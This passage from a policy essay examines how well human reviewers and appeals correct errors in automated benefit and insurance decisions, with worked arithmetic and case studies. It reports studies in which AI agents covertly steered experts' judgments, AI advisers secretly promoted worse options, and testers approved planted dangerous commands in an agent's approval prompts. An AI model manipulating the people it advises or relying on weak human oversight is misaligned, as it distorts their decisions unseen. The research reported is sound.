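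As software improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it. At a 2 percent error rate, reviewers who catch 40 percent of errors will add more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about 0.8 percent of correct outputs. Even for reviewers who catch every error, the limit is about 2 percent.

Errors also get harder to spot as they become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An official who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may miss a bad one for the same reason. She may also stop changing correct drafts, in which case her review has little effect, good or bad.

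Experiments generally support this arithmetic. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Automation bias

Automation bias reduces d. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a bad recommendation despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a Veterans Affairs employee denies a claim because the software missed a medical record. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

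Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

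An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six that the software missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised detection by less than one percentage point. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with this check. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so people with more at stake might do better. But the drop over a session is a bad sign for any office where staff approve drafts all day. If adjudicators caught 13.6 percent of errors and made 1 percent of correct drafts wrong, review would reduce total errors only when the software was wrong more than 6.8 percent of the time.

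Claude Code's users were less passive about larger questions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans. Still, an agency might get a more useful review by asking the reviewer one substantial question, such as whether the worker quit, than by asking her to approve 20 separate paragraphs.

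### The coin-flip experiment

Many adjudicative decisions have more than one defensible answer, so a reviewer can defer to software without missing an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent does the calculations and the expert makes the important decisions. An experiment published in October 2026 tested that assumption.

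Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate whether an advice program raised farms' productivity and recommend expanding or ending it. This involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's AI agent would favor, and another coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favor. The agent made the best honest case for its side, and the analysts didn't know that it had been assigned one.

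On the four decisions about method, analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. The same rate would result if the coin had settled 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts had made the rest independently (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already taken a side abandoned it in 60 percent of cases when an AI agent argued for the other one. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

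The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the decisions about method predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure, but it suggests that software can shape a ruling through the steps that lead up to it. A referee who chooses the outcome herself may still have accepted a draft's account of which facts matter.

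The analysts had good reason to trust the agent's technical work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. But the analysts seem to have extended that trust to questions where the agent had no special authority.

### Whether trained adjudicators would resist

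The experiment measures deference, not missed errors, so the 86 percent figure is not direct evidence about d. A referee who adopts a debatable reading of "good cause" from a draft might still notice that the draft cites the wrong statute. The analysts also had less basis for a judgment of their own than many adjudicators have. They knew statistics but not farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. A Nevada referee hears the witnesses before she sees a draft, so she probably has a view by then.

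The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side. A draft ruling is one-sided in the same way, since it gives the reasons for a single outcome. Without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. An agency that uses one model for every case could therefore push all its referees in the same direction on questions the law leaves open.

Experience may not protect reviewers. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's influence, though 50 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes a study in which real estate agents followed a manipulated listing price as closely as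 students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the real estate agents mostly denied it.

Legal training doesn't remove such effects either. In 2006 Birte Englich and colleagues asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one chose about five. The dice roll was obviously irrelevant to the case, whereas a draft ruling usually deserves some weight.

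Real caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have done better. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score when they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff hadn't been told about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score didn't fit.

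In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The researchers tested them shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. The bail commissioners in Dane County regularly overruled their risk tool.

The main difference between these groups and the analysts may be that the groups had information the software hadn't supplied. A reviewer who saw only "income £340, limit £300" would be of little use to the mother who claimed help with her rent, because the sum is correct. A reviewer who opened the payroll records would see that one of them dated from May. Many of the fraud findings at Michigan's unemployment agency were wrong even when staff had played a part.

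### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty tools seem acceptable, which creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

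The later experiments on perceived fairness support the worry about false security, because a human's brief look at a recommendation was enough to close the fairness gap. As for responsibility, suppose a referee signs a bad draft after eight minutes. The agency can say that she made the decision, and the vendor that its tool only assists. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a workload and a tool that other people chose, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

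Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

One reply is that reviewers fail because of conditions that agencies can change. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It warns against assuming that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that people and machines work better together, or that reviewers have the authority to decide. But it recommends practical measures, such as enough time and proper training for reviewers, and a rule against using them to take the blame. The Allegheny study gives this reply some support, since its caseworkers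 noticed bad scores under ordinary working conditions.

Another reply is that oversight institutions judge a tool before it is used on anyone's case. A legislature that approved the rent software could not know that one mother would stop cleaning offices in May, so somebody still has to look at her file. Public approval can also legitimize a bad tool. For example, Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials had kept the legal problem from it.

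These replies show that individual review is worth having, but Green's demand for evidence still stands. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, recommends human oversight for benefits software, but its *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) also notes that there is little research on what that oversight should look like in practice. An agency that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should at least know how many errors they catch.

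### Designing a review

A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own.

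This may not be enough alone, since analysts who had already taken a side still gave way in 60 percent of cases. The agency should therefore keep the first answer and send the case to a second person if the reviewer later changes it on a question that decides the claim. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. In Nevada, a sensible compromise would be for the referee to record three or four findings of fact right after the hearing, before the draft appears.

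**Reviewers should give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.** If reviewers have to explain their decision only when they overrule the software, agreeing is the easier way to finish. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people performing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But reviewers can copy their reasons from the draft, much as the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, or have a language model write them. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) describes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's worry about "reasons without human reason-givers". It would be better to ask the reviewer for the strongest evidence for the losing side and where in the file she found it, because that is harder to answer from the draft alone.

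**Reviewers need enough time per case.** Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Nevada's drafts take five minutes to produce but 10 to 30 minutes to check. In a seven-hour day, a referee could check 42 cases at 10 minutes each or 14 at 30 minutes each. A daily target of 40 would leave her about 10 minutes per case, which would limit how carefully she could read.

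Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied the same trade-off in 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test. Participants who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's work, so they completed less. An agency that rewards only completed cases would probably give those experts its lowest ratings.

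**Reviewers need the power to overrule a system, and protection when they do.** CDT argues that overseers need actual power to monitor, modify, suspend or end the use of a system. A referee who can correct one ruling but can't report that the tool keeps misreading the same form will have to keep correcting the same error. She also needs to know that disagreeing with the tool won't count against her. If every override leads to an inquiry or needs a supervisor's signature, a random share of her agreements should go through the same steps, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice.

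There is less direct evidence for this measure than for the others. Allegheny's caseworkers overrode wrong scores despite the extra step, so a small burden doesn't stop everyone from overriding. It may still stop people in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could take old cases with known answers, put a realistic mistake into some of the draft decisions, and mix the drafts in with the day's work. The system would stop these drafts before anyone received a letter. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same method.

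Planted errors let agencies measure d, which they otherwise have to guess. They also make errors less rare, which might counteract the effect that Wolfe found. But they have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers who learn to spot an absurd date of birth may still miss a payroll record that is four months old. The agency also needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 27 to 54 percent.

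**Review can focus on refusals or uncertain cases.** If people review only refusals, the only error they can add is paying someone who doesn't qualify. Suppose 2 percent of the software's refusals are wrong and reviewers perform as in the earlier example. For every 1,000 refusals, they would correct 8 wrongful ones and wrongly pay 49 people. Total errors would rise, but the review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful payment. That seems plausible when the refusal leads to an eviction and the agency can recover the overpayment.

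Reviewing only the uncertain cases can also reduce the total number of errors. A tool with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Suppose 12 of them are among the 100 cases where it is least certain. If the same reviewers checked all 1,000 cases, 61 would end up wrong. If they checked only those 100, about 20 would end up wrong, which is about as many as with no review. But the reviewers would have ten times as long for each case. If that let them catch 70 percent of the errors and wrongly change only 3 percent of the correct outputs, about 14 cases would end up wrong.

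This method fails when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The rent program's finding that £340 is more than £300 involves no uncertainty, and neither did Robodebt's arithmetic. So reviewers should also take a random sample of the cases that the software classes as easy and check them against the original documents.

### Signs that review is working

Time records can show that a review didn't happen. Someone who approves a 200-page file in 90 seconds has not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone read the file, because the draft may have been open while the reviewer was away. The agency should compare each review time with the length of the file and look at the fastest approvals, since an average can hide them.

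Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead, because they don't show whether reviewers changed the right cases. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and two offices each change 8.5 percent of its outputs. The first office corrects 85 percent of the errors and changes no correct outputs, so 1.5 percent of its final decisions are wrong. The second corrects only 40 percent of the errors and changes 5 percent of the correct outputs to wrong ones, so 10.5 percent of its final decisions are wrong. To detect this difference, the agency would have to give a sample of the changed cases to experienced adjudicators who don't know what the software or the first reviewer decided. An override rate close to zero is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the software is very good.

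Asking reviewers whether the software helps them is much less useful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers secretly promoted a worse option. In financial decisions, the advice shifted participants' preferences toward that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79 to 87 percent of participants called these advisers helpful. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were similarly poor at recognizing the agent's influence on them.

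The best measure of review is the share of known errors reviewers catch, together with the share of correct drafts they spoil. The break-even condition gives the agency a minimum catch rate. If its software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers spoil 1 percent of the correct outputs, they have to catch more than 19 percent of the errors (0.01 × 0.95/0.05) for review to reduce errors overall. The testers who approved commands for Claude Code had a catch rate of 13.6 percent, which would not have met this minimum.

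## Appeals after a decision

Once a refusal takes effect, the person refused is mostly responsible for spotting any mistake. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why this can work well. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, and a right of appeal lets them act on that knowledge. If most of those who appeal have been wronged, the higher tribunal can concentrate on a small set of cases that contains many of the errors. That may cost less than taking more care over every first decision. The losers' knowledge also explains why the law lets them start appeals, instead of leaving the higher tribunal to pick cases without knowing where the mistakes are.

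The argument requires that wronged people appeal more often than others and that reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones. In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Edward Schwartz argued that if only wronged people appealed, a reviewer could infer from the appeal alone that the first decision was wrong and reverse it without opening the file, but then everyone would appeal. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) stood by his assumption that reviewers consider only what happened in the first case. That assumption is reasonable for a benefits tribunal, which has to base its reasons on the evidence.

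Appeals can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, and that this costs little if they avoid the decisions people would appeal. But officials may also take less care if they expect someone else to fix their mistakes. When software makes the decisions, the threat can influence only the people who build and run it. They can respond with less effort than Shavell's adjudicators, because they can correct a fault once for all future cases.

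### Why a reversal rate can mislead

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. Ten percent of the people wrongly refused appeal (200 appeals), as do 2 percent of the other 8,000 (160 appeals). Reviewers reverse 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see (160) and 5 percent of the correct ones (8). The reversal rate is therefore 168 out of 360, or 47 percent.

Only 20 percent of the refusals are wrong, so a critic would be mistaken to cite this rate as proof that half of them are. The agency would also be mistaken to cite it as proof that its appeals work, because 1,840 of the 2,000 wrong refusals still stand.

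Two variations show how little the rate reveals:

| | Original example | Fewer errors | More weak appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 160 | 40 | 800 |
| Reversals | 168 | 42 | 200 |
| Reversal rate | 47% | 47% | 20% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 1,840 | 460 | 1,840 |

The second agency makes a quarter as many errors as the first but has the same reversal rate. The third makes and corrects as many errors as the first, but its reversal rate is less than half as high because more people with weak cases appeal.

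In general, let m be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of everyone else who appeals. As with human review, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of right decisions they spoil. Then:

reversal rate = [m·a·d + (1−m)·b·f] / [m·a + (1−m)·b]

An agency's reversal rate depends on five quantities, which outsiders can't work out if the agency publishes only the rate. The share of errors that appeals correct depends on just two, the share of wrongly refused people who appeal (a) and the share of those appeals that succeed (d). In the original example, it is a × d = 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 percent. To find this share, an agency has to learn how many of the people who never appealed were wrongly refused, for instance by deciding a random sample of refusals again.

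### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for advance approval in 2024 and refused 4.1 million in full or in part, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, the American Hospital Association's summary of research by the health policy organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

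Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals overturned about 9 percent of all refusals, or some 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. The published data are consistent with an overall error rate of about 9 percent, if all of those refusals were right, or about 81 percent, if they were wrong as often as the ones people appealed.

Newer figures are lower but not comparable to the older ones. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that 67 percent of appeals succeeded in 2025, but that figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers. Rates ranged from 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 percent at Centene. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

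Federal inspectors looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares those results with the inspectors' findings on two more expensive kinds of care. The last column multiplies the two before it:

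| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals overturned a similar share of all refusals for the three types of facility, even though the appeals that were filed succeeded far more often for nursing facilities than for long-term care hospitals. More than four out of five refusals stood for each type.

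The 95 percent figure rises to 99.7 percent for UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objects that the inspectors did not separate medical refusals from administrative ones, and that insurers often reverse a refusal because the provider has sent a missing document. The objection is reasonable, and Justice Powell made a similar point about new evidence in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted in Connole's *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (2026), suggests requiring insurers to give a reason for each reversal, which would show how often AHIP is right. But even where AHIP is right, a patient who needed the care and didn't appeal went without it because of a document that the insurer could have asked for.

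Another explanation is the design of the appeal. A Medicare Advantage appeal goes to the insurer first, and if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Losing there hurts the insurer's published quality rating, so it may prefer to give in. Appeals succeed less often in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes (47 percent), and in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces (43 percent), neither of which has automatic outside review. But automatic review can't be the whole explanation, because insurers gave in only 36 percent of the time in cases about long-term care hospitals, which also get it, and UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of its appealed Medicaid refusals without it.

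Reversals also cost an insurer little if few people appeal. The Medicare Rights Center points out that Medicare pays these plans a fixed monthly amount per member, so they save money when they refuse care. At the rates in the table, an insurer that refuses 100 nursing-facility stays will end up paying for about 17 of them. Medicare's own average payment for such a stay was $16,000 in 2023, so refusing the other 83 would save the insurer roughly $1.3 million, minus whatever it spends on other care for those patients. With savings this large, the threat of appeal that Shavell describes is weak.

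### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, relies heavily on appeal statistics. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

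The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors, knowing that it had a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of patients would appeal. Neither number is solid:

- The 90 percent is a reversal rate. The plaintiffs believe that appeals reverse more than 90 percent of the refusals people challenge, and they treat this as the share of all refusals that are wrong.
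- The 0.2 percent comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The 18 percent appeal rate that inspectors found for nursing-facility admissions is 90 times as high.

Even if both numbers were correct, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 refusals, which would prove 18 errors, not 9,000. Lokken's case shows that a reversal rate can also understate errors. His side appealed and the care stayed uncovered, so if that refusal was wrong, it still counts as correct in the statistics.

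UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it, and they send doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the tool. The company also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for advance approvals in May 2023. If so, the inspectors' figures from June 2024, including a 97 percent reversal rate for naviHealth's refusals, don't measure the tool. Coordinators still use it to help schedule reviews of patients already in a facility. This could influence when coverage ends even if doctors make every refusal, because a doctor can only end coverage once a case is put up for review.

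The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) from March requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the tool's code or data. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company started using the contractor and the tool together, it is unclear which one caused the increase. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September,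 denies the allegations about both the 90 percent and 0.2 percent figures. The court had not yet decided whether the tool determined coverage or whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

### A British disability benefit

Appeal statistics cause the same confusion when officials make the first decision. In Britain, Personal Independence Payment helps disabled people with extra living costs. In recent years, claimants have won about two-thirds of the appeals that reached a tribunal hearing, and campaigners cite this as evidence that officials' decisions are poor. Ministers have preferred to cite shares of all decisions on the benefit, of which claimants had appealed about 9 percent and tribunals had overturned about 5 percent by 2020.

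The ministers' figure includes every decision, even those that gave people everything they asked for, and counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly assessed. The campaigners' figure includes only people who persisted through two stages. The same argument about which decisions to count came up in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

The most common reason tribunals recorded for overturning these decisions was what the claimant told them in person. Many of the first decisions may therefore have been reasonable on the evidence in the file, even though they were wrong about the claimant. A tribunal that had read only the file would have upheld many of them.

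### Who does not appeal

Shavell's first condition fails when a wronged person doesn't know she has been wronged. The mother whose rent claim included a job she had left needs a notice that lists her wages so she can spot the error. Patients leaving a nursing facility first get a notice that their coverage is ending. According to UnitedHealth Group, under federal rules they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal, so they have to appeal to find out whether they have grounds to.

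Patients also have little time to appeal. The notice normally arrives at least two days before coverage ends, and the patient has to appeal by noon on the day before it ends, which can leave her about a day. Yaver notes that older people with cognitive decline find it especially hard to appeal, and that their relatives may have to learn the system during a family crisis. The people with the strongest claim to care can therefore be the least able to appeal. Inspectors found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else.

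Appealing can also be risky. A patient who stays in the facility while she appeals may have to pay for those days if she loses. A British tribunal can reduce a disability award as well as increase it, so someone who appeals a partial award might end up with less money.

Winning an appeal doesn't always end the matter. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing-home operator who said that he had helped residents appeal as many as 12 times to continue their stays and that they had won every time. Each win raises the reversal rate, but a resident who won eleven appeals and didn't file the twelfth would still have had to leave.

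### What gets more people to appeal

Money and professional help seem to affect whether refusals are appealed. In traditional Medicare, the average payment for a stay in 2023 was $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility. Appeal rates for Medicare Advantage refusals follow the same order, at 36, 31 and 18 percent. Providers can appeal for their patients, and they have more reason to do so when more money is at stake. Three kinds of care are too few to prove that higher payments lead to more appeals, and the patients also differ in how ill they are.

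American disability claimants can hire a representative who is paid only if they win, usually out of the back payments. This lets people with no savings afford an appeal, but only when the claim is large enough to interest a lawyer, and a quarter of a $200 overpayment dispute would be a fee of just $50.

Extra steps probably put people off appealing. Since 2013, most British benefit claimants have had to ask the department to reconsider its decision before they can go to a tribunal. Appeals fell by more than half in the following year. The new step explains only part of that fall, because the department was also making fewer of the kinds of decisions that people used to appeal.

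The best experiment on practical help is about applications rather than appeals. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6 percent of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got information and 18 percent of those who were also offered help with the application by phone. If appeals work the same way, offering to fill in the form with people by phone could lead more of them to appeal than sending a clearer letter would. But the extra people who enrolled were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted, so an agency that helps people appeal should check whom the help reaches.

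Help at the hearing itself may matter less. In a trial published in 2012, D. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak offered law students' help to randomly chosen people with unemployment appeals in Massachusetts. The offer had no clear effect on who won, and it lengthened the cases. But many people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, and everyone in the trial already had an appeal under way.

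### Choosing a design

The example with 10,000 refusals can be used to compare reforms:

| Design | Appeals heard | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 160 | 8 | 1,840 |
| Reviewers catch every error they see | 360 | 200 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Twice as many wronged people appeal | 560 | 320 | 8 | 1,680 |
| Every refusal goes to review | 10,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |

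When few people appeal, improving the reviewers corrects few additional errors. Getting another 200 wronged people to appeal would correct four times as many as making the reviewers perfect.

Automatic referral corrects the most errors and protects people who are too ill or frightened to appeal, but it loses the advantage that Shavell identified. In the original example, reviewers hear 2.25 cases for each error they correct, and automatic referral raises that to 6.25. Medicare Advantage offers a sensible compromise: the patient makes the first appeal, and referral after that is automatic. An agency could go further and automatically refer every refusal that would end someone's income or care.

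Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, suggests varying the procedure with an appeal's chance of success. An appeal with very little chance isn't worth hearing, one with a middling chance should get a short screening first, and one with a good chance should go straight to a full appeal. This makes sense if someone can estimate the chances well. But an agency that estimates them from past reversal rates may screen out the kinds of claimant whose appeals the tribunals have always handled badly.

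**A fresh decision** corrects more errors than a legality check does. Caputo observes that courts reviewing an agency often ask whether its decision was plausible rather than correct. Suppose only a quarter of the wrong refusals in the example involve a legal error. A legality check of equal quality would then correct 40 of them, compared with 160 for a fresh decision. A legality check is a poor substitute for rehearing the facts, though it is reasonable as a last stage after a rehearing.

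**Independence** matters because an official who reviews a colleague's decision may share the colleague's assumptions and may report to the same manager. An insurer reviewing its own refusals also has money at stake. Yet insurers reverse nearly all nursing-facility refusals that are appealed, so an internal review can be worth keeping if it is quick and an external review follows. Results should also be public. Robodebt continued for more than two years after Terry Carney first ruled against it, partly because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings.

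Continuing payments during an appeal protects people from the harm that *Goldberg v. Kelly* described and keeps the agency from benefiting when the appeal is slow. American law now gives people in Eldridge's position more than the Supreme Court required. If the government decides that a disabled worker has recovered, he can usually keep his payments during the first stages of an appeal by asking within ten days. He may have to repay them if he loses, which will deter some people with good cases. Without that condition, people with hopeless cases would have a reason to appeal as slowly as possible. A fair compromise would be to demand repayment only from people who appealed in bad faith or can easily afford it.

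Continuing payments during an appeal doesn't help new applicants, who aren't yet receiving any. Their main protection is a fast appeal. When insurers refused care after a hospital stay but later approved it, the refusal still delayed the care by five to six days on average.

### When software hears appeals from software

Nevada's tool drafts rulings on appeals, and other agencies may soon use software for both initial decisions and appeals. The second program may repeat the first one's mistakes. If both use the same outdated payroll record, the appeal will confirm the error, however sophisticated the second program is. In the example, reviewers prone to the same errors as the first program might catch 10 percent of the wrong refusals on appeal instead of 80 percent, which would correct 20 cases and leave 1,980 wrong refusals in place.

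Software could still help with appeals if an agency limited it to reversing refusals. A second program, built by a different supplier, could re-examine all 10,000 refusals, since the extra cases would cost little. Claimants whose refusals weren't reversed could still appeal to a person. The program would have to make few mistaken reversals, because even a 5 percent rate would mean paying 400 people who don't qualify. It should also ask each claimant what the first decision got wrong. Otherwise the review would miss the private knowledge that makes appeals valuable in Shavell's account.

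### Appeals written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to write an appeal. Services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable use a refusal notice and the patient's records to draft appeals to American health insurers, and anyone with a chatbot can do something similar. This eases one worry from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that many welfare recipients couldn't write effectively. A model can also explain the notice and find the deadline, but it can't extend the deadline or remove the risk of owing money.

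Boughey writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. In Australia, the head of the Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair-dismissal claims, has blamed AI for part of a sharp rise in applications. It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from people with good cases who would once have given up.

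The example shows why that distinction matters. Suppose AI raises the appeal rate to 30 percent among people wrongly refused and 15 percent among everyone else:

- Appeals rise from 360 to 1,800 (600 against wrong refusals and 1,200 against right ones).
- Reviewers correct 480 wrong refusals instead of 160.
- The reversal rate falls from 47 to 30 percent.

Appeals now correct three times as many errors, but their success rate has fallen because there are also many more hopeless appeals. An agency that looks only at the rate might conclude that AI has merely increased the number of hopeless appeals.

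The improvement lasts only if the tribunal can keep up. With staff for 360 appeals a year, it would need five years to hear 1,800. If it rushed its reviewers and they caught only 25 percent of the wrong refusals, they would correct 150, fewer than before AI. The appeals would also be harder to judge. The effort of writing used to discourage some people who knew their case was weak, and a clumsy but specific letter could show that its author knew the facts. A model can make even a weak case sound strong, and it may add precedents or symptoms that don't exist.

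Charging a fee would cut the number of appeals, but it would keep out poor claimants more reliably than dishonest ones. It would be better to use a short form on which claimants could state which fact or rule the agency got wrong and what evidence shows this. Reviewers could ignore anything else. A reviewer can check "I left the cleaning job in May, and here is my final payslip" in a minute, whoever wrote it. If hundreds of claimants then cite the same payroll record, the agency can fix the software so that it stops producing these refusals.

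## Audits, suspension and collective remedies

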